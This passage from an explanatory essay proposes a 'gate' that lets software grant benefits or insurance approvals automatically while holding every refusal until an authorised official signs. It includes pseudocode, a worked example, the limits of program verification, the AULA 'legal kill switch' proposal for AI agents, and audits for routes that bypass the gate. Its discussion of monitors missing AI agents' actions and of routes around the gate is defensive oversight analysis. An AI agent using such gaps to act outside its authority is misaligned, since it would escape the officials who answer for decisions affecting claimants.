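With only nine clinicians working 35 hours each, the insurer can review 1,260 requests a week, so the backlog grows by 240. After five weeks it has reached 1,200, nearly a week's work, and new requests will soon miss California's limit of five business days for ordinary cases. (The limit for urgent cases is 72 hours.) The insurer can then hire more clinicians, let the software approve more requests, or cut each review to under 13 minutes, which is the cheapest option but weakens the safeguard most.

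If clinicians approve 600 of the 1,500 patients in the queue, those 600 will have waited several days for care they were always entitled to. But if the software had refused all 1,500 immediately and only 7 per cent had appealed, as in the Michigan fraud cases, 558 of the 600 would have gone without treatment. For most patients, waiting a few days is much less harmful than going without treatment.

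While a case waits for an official's decision, a welfare agency can keep paying someone who already receives a benefit. A new claimant has no payment to continue, so a slow decision feels much like a refusal. SB 1120 has a similar rule for medical treatment, under which an insurer may not stop treatment already under way until the treating doctor has been told and has agreed to a care plan.

Wrong approvals can also harm the person. An agency that wrongly approves a benefit may demand the money back two years later, whereas an insurer that approves an unnecessary scan usually absorbs the cost. The rule should therefore also stop software from deciding that the person must repay.

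### One grant and one refusal

Software can enforce the same rule. The system that assesses claims writes each proposed decision to a record, but it cannot send letters or change payments. Only a separate component, here called the gate, can do that, and it checks the record first.

Take an invented benefit that pays a flat $500 a fortnight. Section 12 of its Act provides for the payment, section 13 lets a computer grant it, and section 14 lets an authorised official refuse or reduce it. The gate could work like this:

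```
required_powers = { "grant":  [s12, s13],
                    "refuse": [s14] }

check(proposal):
    if proposal.amount == 500:  kind = "grant"
    else:                       kind = "refuse"

    if proposal.powers != required_powers[kind]:
        hold("wrong legal power")
    else if kind == "grant":
        issue(proposal)
    else if proposal has no signature:
        hold("needs an official")
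    else if the text has changed since the signature:
        hold("needs a new signature")
    else if the signer is not a delegate for s14 today:
        hold("signer not authorised")
    else:
        issue(proposal)
```

The gate classifies each decision by the amount, regardless of any label the assessing system has attached. A payment of $300 therefore counts as a partial refusal and needs an official.

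Suppose the system proposes $500 for one claimant and cites sections 12 and 13. The gate issues the grant immediately and records that a program decided under section 13.

For another claimant, the system proposes no payment and cites section 14. The gate holds the proposal because nobody has signed it. An official reads the file and signs, but the official's delegation expired last month, so the gate still holds the proposal. A colleague with a current delegation reviews the claim. If the colleague agrees with the refusal and signs, the letter goes out and the log records the colleague's name. If not, the colleague changes the amount to $500 and cites sections 12 and 13, and the gate issues a grant.

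The official's signature covers the exact text of the decision. If the software rewrites the reasons after the official has signed, the signature no longer matches the text and the gate holds the letter.

### Why it is easier to check a request than a program

A regulator might prefer to examine the assessing software itself and establish that it will never issue an unauthorised refusal. McCann (2026) argues in *The Two Boundaries* that no general method can do this. McCann works for the software vendor Mashin and so has a commercial interest in the alternative, but the argument uses standard mathematics.

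The argument rests on Rice's theorem (1953), which concerns properties of what a program does, such as never issuing an unsigned refusal, rather than how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

Suppose a checker could examine any program and determine whether it would ever issue an unsigned refusal. For any program P that issues nothing itself, one could write a new program that runs P and then, if P finishes, issues an unsigned refusal. The new program breaks the rule exactly when P finishes, so checking it would show whether P ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for all programs, so the checker can't exist.

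The gate avoids the problem because it checks only the finished record and does not have to predict what the assessing software will do. It checks whether the amount is $500, whether the cited sections match a list, and whether the signature is valid. Each check ends after a few steps, however complicated the software that produced the record.

The theorem rules out only a method that works for every possible program, and a regulator usually has one particular program to examine. An engineer can often prove exactly what a simple rate calculator will do. McCann accepts that programs in a sufficiently restricted language can be checked, though they can do less. The argument is strongest for AI agents, which write and run their own code or choose their actions as they go. An agent that picks one of ten actions at each of 20 steps has 10²⁰ possible sequences, far too many to test.

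McCann also criticises monitoring. If a monitor covers 99 per cent of the ways a system can act, and each action independently has a 1 per cent chance of escaping it, the chance that at least one of 100 actions escapes is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Independence is a poor assumption for a benefits system that stops every payment by the same route, since a monitor would detect either all the stoppages or none. The assumption is somewhat better for an agent with many tools.

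McCann has built a system on this principle and used a proof-checking program to prove 454 theorems about its design. In 50 timed runs, the median action took 0.23 milliseconds with the checks and 0.24 without them. The checks therefore added no measurable delay, though the official's review does take time.

The main technical difficulty is rebuilding existing systems. McCann says that the separation between calculation and action cannot be added to an existing system as an extra layer, because most agent software mixes the two throughout. Many older benefits systems probably have the same problem. But an agency might get much of the advantage without a full rebuild by moving permission to write to the payment system from the old program to a gate.

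### A proposal for AI agents

In the example, one agency owns the gate and writes the list of powers. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), a version that would work between organisations. The paper argues that an organisation's own access controls can determine which resources an AI agent can reach, but can't establish the authority under which the agent acts.

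Each agent in the paper's proposed registry would carry "smart legal instruments", which are legal terms that software can evaluate. The system would check each proposed act against those terms before the agent carries it out. Withdrawing the agent's authority would be a "legal kill switch", in the paper's terms.

An instrument can also include a clause that incorporates the legislation and court decisions in force at the time of each act. This addresses the fault in the Australian cancellations, where the software kept following a repealed version of the statute. But somebody would still have to translate the amendment into terms the software could apply. Changing "must" to "may" also requires a judgement about the job seeker's circumstances, which no list of conditions can make. AULA provides for some "semantic evaluation" alongside fixed clauses, but a check that has to interpret language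 loses the simplicity that makes the gate reliable.

AULA is still largely an untested design. The paper describes two open protocols, LARC and AURA, but its open questions include the protocol specification, a formal account of the threats AULA must withstand and its basis in legislation. AULA is also aimed at agents that deal with other organisations, so most welfare and lending systems would need only the simpler gate.

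### Policies that are themselves unlawful

A gate enforces whatever policy its owner gives it. McCann writes that a well-governed system with a bad policy "faithfully executes the bad policy". If Robodebt had run behind a gate that required a valid section number and an official's signature, officials could still have signed hundreds of thousands of properly recorded demands for money that people did not owe.

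The policy is at least easier to read than the software. In the example, the entire policy is a table of two decision types and three sections of an Act, plus a list of delegates. A government lawyer can compare it with the statute in minutes, which nobody could do with a scoring model, and can repeat the comparison whenever Parliament amends the Act.

### Influence that never reaches the gate

The gate applies to decisions, so it has no effect on software that determines which cases anyone will review. *AllotNet*, the aid-ranking tool that is not allowed to reject anyone, builds its queue within a fixed budget. If there is money for 290 of 1,000 households, the household ranked 291st gets nothing, although neither the software nor a person has refused it.

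The errors in such rankings can be large. AllotNet has so far been trained only on synthetic data, but its paper cites a programme in Togo that ranked households by their mobile phone records to reach the poorest 29 per cent. In the rural evaluation, the programme missed 53 per cent of the households it was meant to reach. A rule against automatic refusals would not have helped those households. Where money is limited, the gate would have to count a ranking below the cut-off as a refusal and require an official to sign for it.

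Even without a limited budget, clinicians in an approve-only system can guess the software's assessment before reading a file, because they receive only the files it did not approve. The insurer could make the assessment harder to guess by mixing in some files that the software would have approved, but this would require extra reviews and a short wait for those patients.

A bill before the Minnesota Legislature would address AI's influence on decisions directly by requiring the physician who reviews a refusal to attest in writing that nobody used AI in the process. The requirement would cover rankings and summaries as well as final decisions, but it would also forbid a tool that finds an overlooked test result in the patient's favour. The physician also may not know whether software put the file together.

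### Signatures without thought

An official's credential proves that the official, or someone using their account, approved the text, but not that anyone considered it. The evidence on rubber-stamping suggests that many officials will approve text without considering it. A gate can slow careless approval, for instance by accepting only one signature per file, which would have prevented the batch approvals at the New South Wales revenue agency. It can also reject a signature from an official who never opened the file.

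Requiring the official to write reasons before signing would help more. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* points out that American courts often can't judge whether an expert agency reached the right answer, but they can check whether it gave reasons and considered the whole record. The agency must also give its true reasons, not a justification invented afterwards. A gate that stores the reasons with the signature makes an invented justification easier to detect. But a language model can draft plausible reasons in seconds, so a regulator would need to know whether the official wrote them.

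Another design would let the gate check the reasoning as well as the signature. In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Leonelli (2026) proposes using a language model only to extract facts from a claimant's documents. A separate, inspectable model would then reason from those facts to a result. This model would be a Bayesian network, which uses probabilities to represent how facts bear on one another. For a benefit claim, the network would always include employment, income, residency and contribution record. If the extracted facts contradicted each other, the network would send the language model back to the documents.

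A claimant could then challenge a particular link in the network, such as the weight it gives to a short period abroad. But the design is conceptual, and Leonelli says its least certain part is the translation of ordinary language into the network's fixed categories. If the language model misreads a letter in a way that is consistent with the other facts, the network's inferences will be valid but based on the error.

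### What a regulator must verify, and what it gains

A regulator still has to establish that the gate works, but this is a much smaller job than examining the assessing software. In the example, the decision is a grant or a refusal, the powers are right or wrong, and the signature is missing, out of date because the text has changed, from someone without authority, or valid. That makes 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 combinations. The gate should issue a grant with the right powers whatever the signature, and a refusal with the right powers only if the signature is valid. That covers five combinations, and the gate should hold the decision in the other 11. An inspector could test all 16 in an afternoon.

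It is harder to show that no decision can bypass the gate. In the Australian system, the Secretary's pause missed a second route to cancellation, and a gate on only one route would have missed it too. The inspector should therefore list every account that can change a payment or send a letter, and ask why any account other than the gate's needs that permission. Staff who can edit the list of delegates, or switch the gate off in an emergency, need particular attention. Comparing the gate's log with the payments that stopped would reveal routes that the agency had forgotten or not disclosed.

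If those checks succeed, the regulator has better evidence about authority than most agencies can now supply. The log records the power, the official and the time for every refusal, and the regulator can search all of it instead of taking a sample. If 1 per cent of an agency's refusals lack an authorised signature, an inspector who reads 60 files at random has a 55 per cent chance of finding none of them, while a search of the full log would find them all. Because the agency controls the log, the regulator should receive a copy of each entry when the gate makes it, before anyone has a reason to change it.
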